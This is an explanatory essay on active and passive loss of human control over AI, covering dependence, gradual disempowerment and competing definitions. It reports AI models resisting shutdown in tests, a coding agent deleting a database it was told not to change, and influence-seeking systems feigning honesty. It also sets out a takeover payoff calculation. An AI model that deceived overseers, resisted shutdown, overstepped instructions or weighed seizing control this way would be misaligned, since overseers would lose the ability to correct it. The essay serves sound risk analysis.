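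Active loss of control has three requirements. The system must be able to undermine control, which could involve deceiving the people who oversee it, carrying out long plans, or copying itself to other computers. It must also tend to use those abilities, either because somebody directs it to or because it is misaligned, meaning it tends to behave in ways its developers, its users or society did not intend. Finally, people must give it an opportunity, which Bengio and colleagues break down into how critical the system's work is, what it can reach, and what it has permission to do.

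In February 2026 they judged that AI systems showed early signs of the necessary capabilities but could not combine them over long periods in the real world. Models can now complete much longer tasks than they could then, so this judgement may already be too reassuring. Some models have resisted shutdown in laboratory tests.

Passive loss of control needs only useful systems, people who rely on them, and weak oversight. The hypothetical hospital has all of these, although its cancer system has no plans and could not copy itself.

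Drift into dependence requires less of the machines than a revolt does, but it isn't necessarily more likely to end in disaster. People would have to keep failing to correct the problem for years, even though the machines weren't resisting them.

| | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | Deception, disabled monitoring, attempts to gain access | Few people who can do the work unaided, reviewers who approve everything, no tested fallback |
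| Speed | Possibly very fast once it begins | Usually years, though the final failure can be sudden |
| Obstacle to reversing it | The system may work against people | Lost skills, the cost of stopping, and people who benefit from carrying on |
| Main remedies | Making systems safer, testing and monitoring them, restricting their access | Practice, fallbacks, alternative suppliers, limits on delegation |

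The warning signs of active loss of control are hard to find because a capable system might hide them. The signs of passive loss are visible in staffing records and budgets, but each one can look like good management. For example, a hospital that stops replacing radiologists who leave saves money and may even improve its results that year.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) likens sudden loss of control to the 1973 military coup in Chile, in which a powerful organisation secretly turned against the government it was supposed to serve. It likens gradual loss of control to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Automated trading programs reacted to one another's sales, and American shares lost almost $1 trillion in value and then rebounded in less than half an hour.

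The flash crash shows that a gradual loss of control can end in a sudden collapse, since markets had adopted automated trading over years before prices fell within minutes. It is a poor example of a permanent loss of control, because prices recovered almost at once.

The two kinds of loss also call for remedies at different stages. Chin would deal with sudden loss mainly before anyone uses the system, by halting development when models approach dangerous levels. Halting development is harder to justify for gradual loss, because the ability that makes a system risky is the one people want. Most remedies therefore have to come later, when organisations decide how to use AI and governments decide how to support the people it displaces.

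### Getting what people can measure

A single hospital can lose control of one system while the society around it remains in charge. *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes how a whole society might lose control. It starts from the fact that machine learning works best on goals that are easy to measure over a short time, because a program can try a huge number of strategies and keep those that improve the score.

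Suppose a city wants its police to reduce crime and judges them by reported crimes:

reported crimes = actual crimes × share that victims report

If there are 1,000 crimes and victims report half of them, the police record 500. They could bring this down to 400 by preventing 200 crimes, or by making the forms so tedious that only 40 per cent of victims fill them in. An AI system that the city rewards for lowering the number would get the same reward either way, and making forms tedious is much easier than preventing crimes.

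The city could notice and start surveying victims directly. Christiano expects corrections like this to work for a while. But as the systems become more complex, people would need AI to design the corrections too, and they would also have to judge that AI by something measurable. Companies would learn to raise profits by manipulating customers and regulators. If shareholders tried to use their wealth to change things, their advisers would only make them believe they had succeeded.

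People would really be getting richer for part of this time, so they would disagree about whether anything was wrong. Christiano, who called this scenario "going out with a whimper", thinks there might never be a moment when everyone recognised the problem. A country that slowed down would fall behind the others economically and militarily.

Police forces and companies gamed their numbers long before machine learning, as Christiano recognises. His argument depends on AI worsening this problem faster than it improves measurement, and he offers no data on that. AI could also help the city, for example by reading every complaint and finding the victims who gave up on the form. Which effect is larger probably depends on who controls the measurements, because a police force that chooses its own figures has little reason to look for crimes it failed to record.

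In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why it might be impossible to go back. He imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI employees. People would then have no other way to get the work done, and the AI employees would be powerful enough to stop anyone who tried to undo the arrangement. The first obstacle is a passive loss of control, and the second is an active one.

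### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, developed the idea into a more detailed argument about economies, cultures and states. They reason as follows:

1. These systems serve people reasonably well at present, though far from perfectly.
2. They do so partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need people's work and thought.
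3. As AI replaces people, the systems need them less, and people's deliberate choices also lose force.
4. AI pursues any existing incentives that are bad for people more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others.
6. People end up unable to influence what happens to them, possibly to the point where they cannot meet their basic needs.

The second step, which is the most original, concerns why the economy serves workers. Nobody had to design it to do so, because it could not run without them. A coffee shop serves customers because they have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century.

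If AI does the work, the money goes mostly to whoever owns the AI. Suppose that workers earn $60 of every $100 in a country and owners earn the other $40. AI then doubles wages but multiplies the owners' income by ten. The workers' share becomes

120 ÷ (120 + 400) ≈ 23 per cent

Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a case in which people are twice as rich but have much less influence over what the economy produces. Sienicki and Sienicki also accept that people could permanently lose their influence over the future while remaining alive and prosperous.

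The loss becomes absolute when people cannot afford what they need. Although AI can make many things cheaper, it can't make more land. If everyone in the example spends the same share of their income on land, the portion workers buy falls from 60 per cent to 23 per cent, even though their wages have doubled. If the owners' income keeps growing faster than wages, workers could eventually be unable to afford somewhere to live or grow food.

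Wages might not give much warning. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, because people become more productive at the tasks that remain, then collapse shortly before AI takes over the last ones. The model assumes that AI eventually does everything, so it can't show whether this will happen, but it is a reason not to take rising wages as proof of safety.

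Culture also depends on people, because ideas spread from one person to another. An idea that destroyed the communities that believed it would usually disappear with them. If AI systems write, choose and pass on most of what people read, a harmful idea could survive with fewer human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, news outlets wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data for later models. People could then easily get other companies' models to behave the same way. The harm was small, and companies now usually train their models not to do this, so the example is better evidence that such patterns can spread than that people can't stop them.

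Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Officials and soldiers can refuse orders, and a ruler who goes too far risks losing their support. AI could do much of this work without refusing. The closest precedent is the rentier state, which gets most of its income from a source such as oil instead of from taxing its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such governments have less need to listen to their citizens.

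*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) also makes this comparison, and recommends that governments tax AI use before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. It exaggerates the danger by claiming that most people in countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Those governments have spent a lot on their citizens while giving them little political power, which fits relative disempowerment better. Norway is a more hopeful case. It was already a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil, and it still is one. So a government can gain a huge income that doesn't depend on its citizens' work and still answer to them, at least if it had strong institutions beforehand. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and its army, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state hardly needs people at all.

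Kulveit and colleagues think that relying on a healthy government to protect people from a bad economy could just move the problem. A government could replace lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. But citizens who used to fund the state would then depend on it for money, and the companies could use their profits to lobby against the taxes. Whether the payments continued would depend entirely on politics.

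People as a whole could lose influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so making individual systems obedient would not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy and of major business decisions, limiting what people may delegate, and making democratic institutions faster and more representative. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this loss of influence.

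There is little sign of this drift in employment figures so far. Bengio and colleagues describe national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no effect of AI on overall employment. Other studies found falling employment among younger workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. That fits the worry about people never learning a skill, but it falls far short of an economy that doesn't need people.

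### Would adoption be slow enough to correct?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to remain in charge. They call AI "normal" to say that people should not treat it as a separate species or a potential superintelligence. The term does not imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They present this view as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and advice on how to treat it.

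The prediction depends on the difference between inventing something and using it. In slides for a talk at the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates the invention of new methods from the development of useful products and their spread through the economy. He sees a big gap between a model that does well in tests and a product that people find useful. If organisations take decades to change how they work, they have time to notice mistakes and correct them.

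Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a growing share of people's jobs to consist of controlling AI, according to the critical response *AI is Not Normal Technology*. A summary of *AI as Normal Technology* lists methods of control beyond having a person approve each decision, including audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving each system as few permissions as possible. It also reports that they want governments to make society more resilient rather than try to keep AI in a few hands, which could create single points of failure. Greater resilience would help against dependence whether or not their forecast is right.

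A later guide, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, warns readers against adopting that view just because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them in 2025. It argues that one product should not change anyone's forecast that much. The same caution applies to impressive results. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, shows that methods have advanced very quickly, but it isn't direct evidence of how quickly hospitals or governments will hand over their decisions.

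The evidence on adoption is mixed. Bengio and colleagues report that general-purpose AI spread faster in the United States than the personal computer or the internet did. The share of American workers using it rose from 30 per cent in December 2024 to 46 per cent by the middle of 2025. But workers can use AI without giving up control, as when they ask a chatbot to improve an email. At Google DeepMind, AI wrote most of the code in late 2026, but people still steered or contributed to most code changes. At least for now, this fits the forecast that people's jobs will shift towards controlling AI.

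The disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues is therefore largely about whether controlling AI will remain real work for people. If it does, economies and governments will still need people, and the tie between them will hold. Before Narayanan and Kapoor published the essay, Kulveit and colleagues had already predicted that companies that insist on close human oversight will lose business to those that don't, and that AI will work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee.

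Competition doesn't always push in that direction, because customers and insurers may prefer a company that can catch its own mistakes. Human control would be better measured by how often reviewers overrule a system, how often they are right when they do, and whether anyone acts on their decisions than by the number of people employed to control AI. That number would include reviewers who approve everything and so exercise no control. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude superintelligent AI from their forecast about jobs because they consider the usual idea of it incoherent. If AI did become much better than people at controlling other AI, they would need a different argument.

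### Would people fight back?

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues make people too passive. He objects that in their feedback loops, people's loss of influence leads to more loss of influence, but never to a backlash that slows it. He points to the Luddites, who smashed textile machines in England in 1811 and 1812, and to the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike partly to get rules on the use of AI. He expects more such conflict, perhaps even before very advanced AI arrives, because people will react to what they think is coming.

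Jedlička is surely right that people would resist, but resistance doesn't always succeed, and he concedes that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. The writers had power because the studios needed their scripts. Workers who have already been replaced can't threaten to stop working, so a strike is most effective before the problem is severe. This suggests that the timing of resistance matters more than whether people object. Kulveit and colleagues add that governments could use AI to predict and shut down protests.

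Opponents may also be divided. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for signs of disempowerment in people's conversations with chatbots, predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. The people on those teams would have reasons to defend the technology. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose jobs depend on AI companies. Such a group would make an AI system harder to switch off, much as users did when they protested against OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o. Part of his objection therefore strengthens the argument from dependence.

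He also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese government controls companies more tightly. If some countries keep people in important roles, others could learn from them or turn to them for help. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that countries which limit AI may become poorer and weaker than those which don't. The outcome may depend on how large the gap gets, because a country can accept being 10 per cent poorer than its neighbours for a long time but might not accept having an army that is certain to lose.

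Another reply is that people will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for what AI agents do, makes this point and argues that the protection against most kinds of disempowerment is therefore political. Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections could continue, but they worry that politicians would ask AI which laws to pass and how to write them, until electing a new government changed little of what the government did. A parliament could test this by checking whether its members can explain the laws they vote for and whether policies change after an election.

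*preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions the starting point instead. If institutions already serve people badly, or if people can no longer agree on what is true, the means of correction may be weaker than Kulveit and colleagues assume. They say they don't think present institutions satisfy everyone or are necessarily just. But the objection still matters for measuring a decline in human influence, because the measurement means little without knowing how much influence people had to begin with.

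### How dependence can help a misaligned system

The two kinds of loss can also happen together. People who can't follow how a system works may be unable to tell whether it is misaligned, especially if it performs well in tests. As they come to rely on it, they give it more important work, wider access and more permissions, which provide the opportunities that active loss of control requires.

In the second half of his 2019 post, Christiano suggested that training might produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such a system would do well in training, because good performance is how it gains influence. Developers who gave more responsibility to systems that seemed honest would reward the ones best at seeming honest. He did not know how often this would happen. It could be rare, because training adjusts systems gradually and might produce ones that mostly do what people want before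 they are sophisticated enough to pretend.

If such systems did exist, they would have good reason to be helpful for as long as people could manage without them. Suppose that a misaligned system gains 1 by continuing to behave well. It gains 5 if it seizes control and people can't recover, and nothing if people recover and remove it. If r is the chance that people recover, an attempt is worth

5 × (1 − r)

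This is more than 1 only when r is below 80 per cent. If people have a 90 per cent chance of recovering, the attempt is worth 0.5, so the system keeps behaving well. If their skills and fallbacks decline until the chance falls to 70 per cent, the attempt is worth 1.5. The system has not changed, but people's growing dependence has made it dangerous. Tests that people ran while they still had good fallbacks might have found nothing wrong.

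A system that doesn't weigh its prospects this way would not respond to a fallback, so the calculation applies only to a fairly sophisticated kind of misalignment. The numbers are also invented, but the direction of the effect holds more generally, because anything that makes a takeover less likely to last also makes it less attractive.

Christiano expected the worst failure to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when people would be least able to recover. A few automated systems would fail, making conditions less like those in which the others had learned to work, and more would fail as a result. Some might be seeking influence while others were just breaking down, and people might not be able to tell the difference at first. He found it hard to see how people could withstand this without a large and expensive effort to reduce their dependence on machines. They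 might also have little warning, because if engineers catch every small failure early, there may be no medium-sized one to persuade anybody that the effort is worthwhile.

A revolt might not involve fighting. Christiano imagines military leaders who give an order and find that their automated forces don't carry it out. They try to respond, but the response relies on the same kind of systems. One commenter on his post objected that readers had wrongly taken his scenarios to exclude robot armies, since the machines would end up controlling military force that people couldn't overcome. Passive loss of control can therefore give machines the military power they would otherwise have to win by revolt.

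This overlap affects the choice of remedies. A company that fears a misaligned model may use other models to monitor it, but the company then depends on those models too. Christiano thought that if AI systems became more sophisticated than people, defences against them would also have to be automated, and influence-seeking systems might compromise those defences. Fallbacks that people run themselves avoid this problem but are slower and more expensive. For example, the cancer system at the hypothetical hospital would have no way to alter the evidence from a monthly drill, whether it was failing by accident or hiding something.

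## How researchers, companies and governments define loss of control

Whether the hypothetical hospital has lost control of its cancer system depends on whose definition it uses. Older industries also define "loss of control" in different ways. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found in *The Loss of Control Playbook* that it can mean a car leaving the driver's intended path, an outsider obtaining personal data, or a company losing radioactive material. They had hoped to borrow a definition for AI, but none of these was suitable.

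How an organisation defines loss of control affects what it tests. A company that defines it as a machine escaping its operators will test its machines. If the definition also includes operators becoming dependent on the machine, somebody has to test whether they can still manage without it.

### Malfunctions and human autonomy

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They put loss of control under malfunctions, alongside failures such as made-up facts and faulty code. They cover over-reliance mainly under systemic risks, in a section on human autonomy (people's ability to make informed choices and act on them). Their definition of loss of control allows for a passive kind, but their summary describes only systems that operate outside anyone's control.

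The division makes sense because researchers can test a model for deception before its release, but may have to follow its users for years to learn whether it weakens their judgement. The remedies differ too. For over-reliance, Bengio and colleagues discuss teaching people to use AI well, and "reliance drills" that check whether employees follow it too readily.

But a hospital can become unable to do without a cancer system that works exactly as its manufacturer intended. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the loss isn't mainly one of personal autonomy, since it falls on the hospital as an organisation. Bengio and colleagues note that some researchers argue people whose decision-making has weakened could become worse at overseeing AI in critical sectors, but they call such wider effects highly speculative and point out that nobody has a good way to measure them. The argument from dependence relies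 on this link between weaker decision-making and worse oversight, and because the subject is divided in two, each group of researchers can easily leave the link to the other.

The report also covers only general-purpose AI, so it excludes a system that only reads lung scans, no matter how much a hospital depends on it. Most official definitions have the same limit.

### Control as setting and achieving goals

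Chin and colleagues start from what people want to do rather than what a machine might do. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens anyway. Someone who plans to get rich by winning the lottery isn't in control even if they win, because the plan doesn't work reliably. A farmer with a great harvest who can't cook still goes hungry, so control over a thing can differ from control over what people want from it.

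On this definition, a claim that control has been lost should specify who lost it and at what level. Chin and colleagues use the *Titanic* as an example. If the iceberg had flooded four compartments, the crew would have lost those compartments but kept the ship afloat, but it flooded five and they lost the ship. With enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, the company would probably still have achieved its more important goal of getting the passengers to New York.

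Chin and colleagues set four conditions for being in control, and the hospital has trouble with all of them.

People must be able to set goals and change them. A tourist stuck in traffic on the way to the airport can take another road, book a later flight or cancel the trip, and each change protects a goal that matters more. Expensive AI can make this harder, because an organisation may keep an old goal if replacing the system would cost too much. If doctors learned that one kind of slow-growing tumour rarely needs treatment, a hospital might want to stop looking for it and concentrate on faster-growing ones. It would need the manufacturer to agree to retrain the system.

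They also need a working control loop. The hospital's loop fails at sensing because the hospital has little evidence of missed tumours other than the system's own output.

The third condition is Ashby's requisite variety. In its simplest form, it is a piece of counting:

number of different outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

This holds if different disturbances, met with the same response, lead to different outcomes. If a heater has three settings and there are twelve possible outdoor temperatures, at least one setting has to serve four or more of them, so the room will end up at four or more different temperatures. To keep the room at one temperature all year, the heater needs twelve settings. Chin and colleagues use the idea more loosely, for any capacity to cope with what happens, including speed. A thermostat that took a reading once a year, for example, would fail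 however powerful the heater was.

They distinguish a system's intrinsic variety (what it could do) from its effective variety (what it will actually do). With only two radiologists left, the hospital lacks intrinsic variety, and hiring more would help. A hospital that kept all its radiologists but forbade them to overrule the machine would have plenty of intrinsic variety but too little effective variety, so hiring more would not help.

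The payments company Klarna ran short of intrinsic variety after it gave much of its customer service to an AI assistant. Klarna reported that the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month and did the work of 700 people. It resolved routine queries in under two minutes, while human staff took eleven. The company cut back its hiring, but service got worse in unusual cases. The chief executive later admitted that the cuts had gone too far, and began hiring people again. Klarna could recover because plenty of people outside the company still knew how to deal with customers, whereas a hospital that needed radiologists again couldn't hire any if nobody had trained them.

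The last condition is that the goals of the parts must serve the goals of the whole. Suppose the hospital's contract pays the manufacturer a bonus if the system raises few false alarms, which are easy to count. The manufacturer can earn more by making the system less sensitive, and the tumours it misses as a result may not be found for years.

The hospital could fail on all four counts without the system gaining any power. Courts could lose control in a similar way, without any AI running them. Anyone can now use AI to produce fake evidence with little effort, but checking it takes a lot of work, so large amounts of it could leave judges unable to decide cases properly.

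An advertising campaign in South Korea shows how an ordinary company can lose control when its staff skip proper checks, even if an AI tool does what they asked. In May 2026, on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, Starbucks Korea promoted a tumbler it called a "tank", with a slogan that many people took as mocking the country's democracy movement. According to the company's internal investigation, staff had asked an AI tool for a rhyming phrase. The approval process had four stages and involved seven people, but some reportedly signed off without opening the attachments, and somebody added the slogan later without sending it for approval. The chief executive lost his job.

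This definition is weak as a test of dependence because people can stay in control by aiming for less. If the hospital stopped trying to find out which tumours it misses and aimed only to process four hundred scans a day, it would still meet the definition by setting a goal and reliably achieving it. Chin and colleagues partly guard against this by requiring lower-level goals to serve higher-level ones and by counting the replacement of a productive goal with a worse one as a failure. But somebody has to judge which goal is worse, and after thirty years the people judging may never have known a hospital whose staff could read scans themselves.

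### Severity and persistence

Chin and colleagues accept that, by their definition, people have long been losing control of things. Stix and colleagues worry that such a broad term would lead to "crying wolf", and that officials would stop taking loss of control seriously. They prefer to grade events by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They collected 40 loss-of-control scenarios from 130 works, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the damage.

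| Grade | Meaning | Concrete scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm that people can easily contain | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great harm that people can contain, though with difficulty | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | The most severe and permanent harm, such as human extinction | 4 |

The line between the first two grades is at about $1.4 billion of damage. The American government once used $1 billion as its threshold for treating a cyberattack on data as a national event, and Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. They convert damage into a score out of 100:

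score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

Each tenfold increase in damage adds about 7 points, and the $1.4 billion threshold scores 62. The least damaging of the twelve scenarios would cost $30 billion, which scores 71.

Stix and colleagues use this one number for both severity and persistence. They argue that harm which is harder to stop usually costs more, and that the two measures are roughly equivalent for their twelve scenarios. That may well be true of a pandemic or a war, but dependence can be hard to reverse even when it does little damage. If a fault in the hospital's system did $50 million of damage, it would score 52 for both severity and persistence, even if the hospital needed ten years to train new radiologists. The event would count as a deviation because the damage is small, although deviations are supposed to be easy to contain.

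They also leave human disempowerment out of the taxonomy because it is too uncertain for their method. In their account, heavy dependence on AI could lead to loss of control but is not a form of it. They expect economic and strategic pressure to lead people to give AI more important work and wider access, until society reaches what they call a state of vulnerability. A misaligned system or an ordinary malfunction could then set off a loss of control.

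Barrett and colleagues describe a disagreement among researchers. Some treat losing control of an AI system as a harm in itself, but researchers more often treat it as a hazardous state that may lead to harm. A person whose well-being depends on a system that nobody controls is in danger even while the system works. On a scale based on damage, a hospital that depends on such a system gets no score until patients come to harm, when it may be too late to rebuild the fallback.

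### Warning signs in the machine

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. The institute, an American think tank, defines loss of control as a state in which a system has strayed so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. It proposes seven indicators:

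- scheming, or secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to cooperate
- manipulating vulnerable users or operators
- deceiving people
- acting to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement
- acquiring resources without permission
- competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation
- drifting away from its intended behaviour over time

The institute also has a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 0, nobody has observed any of the indicators. At level 1 they appear only in research, at level 2 in isolated incidents in real use, and at level 3 in a consistent pattern. Level 4 involves widespread incidents and measurable harm. At level 5, the means of control have broken down and attempts to correct the system don't work.

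All seven indicators describe the behaviour of an AI system rather than the people who use it. The hospital would stay at level 0 even after its last radiologist retired, as long as its system behaved well. This is odd, because the institute expects loss of control to emerge gradually, as models gain influence over society, the economy and people's decisions. It could add an eighth indicator, such as how long an organisation can operate without its AI system or how many of the system's errors staff can catch unaided.

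### What governments and companies count

Developers can follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". As Barrett and colleagues quote it, the definition also lists where the risk may come from, including misalignment, deception, self-replication and power-seeking, all of which concern the model. The list doesn't include over-reliance, although the quoted wording could cover it, since an organisation that depends on a model too heavily to stop it has in a sense lost the ability to shut it down.

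The word "reliably" causes a different problem. Stix and colleagues mention a coding agent that deleted an entire database after its user had told it not to change anything. Read literally, the EU's definition covers this. The international report's does not, because the user had a clear path to regaining control. Stix and colleagues doubt that the EU meant to include such cases, since the code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, with a significant impact on the European market. (Bengio and colleagues use "systemic" for the effects of widespread use, so the same risk is systemic in the code and a malfunction in their report.)

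A US bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 defines loss of control by listing kinds of misbehaviour, such as disobeying instructions, changing safety limits without permission or resisting shutdown. A machine that did exactly what people told it to would not meet the definition, even if they could no longer live without it. China's first *AI Safety Governance Framework*, from September 2024, also warns about how machines might behave, saying that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people.

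Scientists from China, the United States and eleven other countries accepted a broader definition in Singapore in 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) includes "passively ceding control" as well as systems that undermine control in pursuit of their own goals. It adds that people could lose control as AI gradually gains economic, cultural and political influence, or give it up by deliberately releasing highly independent agents. Some agents already earn cryptocurrency to cover their own running costs.

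Casper and Mindermann's research priorities are narrower than their definition of loss of control. They want researchers to measure abilities such as evading oversight, and how often models use them, but for gradual change they recommend little more than better understanding and informed discussion. They are more specific about dependence inside AI companies, where developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI. Staff may struggle to understand and verify that oversight, so they call for research on how to check it.

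In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models, according to Bengio and colleagues. Chin and colleagues describe how several companies treat loss of control. Google DeepMind considers models that could undermine human control. Elon Musk's company xAI makes loss of control one of its two main categories of risk and measures tendencies such as deception and sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Sycophancy can encourage people to rely on a system, but xAI does not measure this reliance.

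Meta comes closest to covering dependence. Its 2026 framework addresses failures in the company's ability to understand and oversee its AI systems, and people could lose that ability by falling out of practice. But its examples of possible causes are all abilities of the model, such as doing AI research by itself, recognising a test, or behaving differently when it detects monitoring.

Companies may define the risk this way because of what they can change. Meta can test whether a model can detect that it is being monitored, but it can't make a hospital keep its radiologists. It could still examine its own dependence by counting how many of its researchers can check a model's work without help from another model.

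Three cases bring out the differences between the definitions:

| Definition | An agent deletes a database but is easy to stop | A model copies itself and nobody can stop it | People can't manage without a model that does as they ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes, if read literally | Yes | Probably not |
| Bengio and colleagues | No | Yes | Only if they have no clear way back |
| Casper and Mindermann | No | Yes | Only if they have no clear way back |
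| Stix and colleagues | No, a deviation | Yes, if the damage is great | Outside the taxonomy |
| Institute for Security and Technology | A warning sign | Yes | No |
| Chin and colleagues | Yes, at a low level | Yes, if it disrupts people's goals | Yes, for any goal they can't reliably achieve or change |

The answers in the last column are the least certain because most of these definitions were written with the middle column in mind. For Bengio and colleagues and for Casper and Mindermann, the answer depends on what counts as a clear way back. The hospital could train new radiologists in about ten years, which a government might consider a clear way back, but a patient whose scan is due this month would not.

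### Did people ever have control, and should they want it?

Chin and colleagues cite Lee (2021) for the objection that people never had control and so can't lose it. Watson and Brezovec (2025) similarly argue that political systems are more like turbulent ecologies than machines, and that outsiders can disturb such a system but never command it. They recommend working with a system's own logic instead.

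Chin and colleagues reply that this is close to what they mean by control, so much of the disagreement is about what the word means. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock without directing each sheep, and a government can change how companies behave by changing their incentives. Chin and colleagues would say that anyone who can reliably get the result they want by such means is in control, though imperfectly.

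Lee is right that nobody has complete control, but the argument from dependence requires only that people have less control than before. Ten years ago the hospital could read its scans without the machine, and now it can't, so it has lost some ability whether or not one calls that ability control. The objection is stronger when applied to whole societies. Nobody ever ran the world economy the way a board runs a hospital, so it is harder to say how much control there was to lose.

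The philosopher Sven Nyholm (2022) asks whether control is always worth having. He notes that it can be direct or indirect, and robust or fragile. Self-control is usually good, but control over other people, as in slavery, is not, so some forms of control over AI might also be wrong. Vacek (2023) answers that people should want limited but still considerable control over AI.

Nyholm's point is a reason to be cautious about some ways of keeping AI in check, but not to accept dependence. A hospital that keeps its own radiologists in practice preserves something closer to self-control, and it doesn't dominate anybody. This fits well with Chin and colleagues' definition, which requires only that people be able to achieve what matters to them, not that they control AI. If Nyholm is right, fallbacks become more attractive, because people who can manage without a machine have less need to control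 it strictly.
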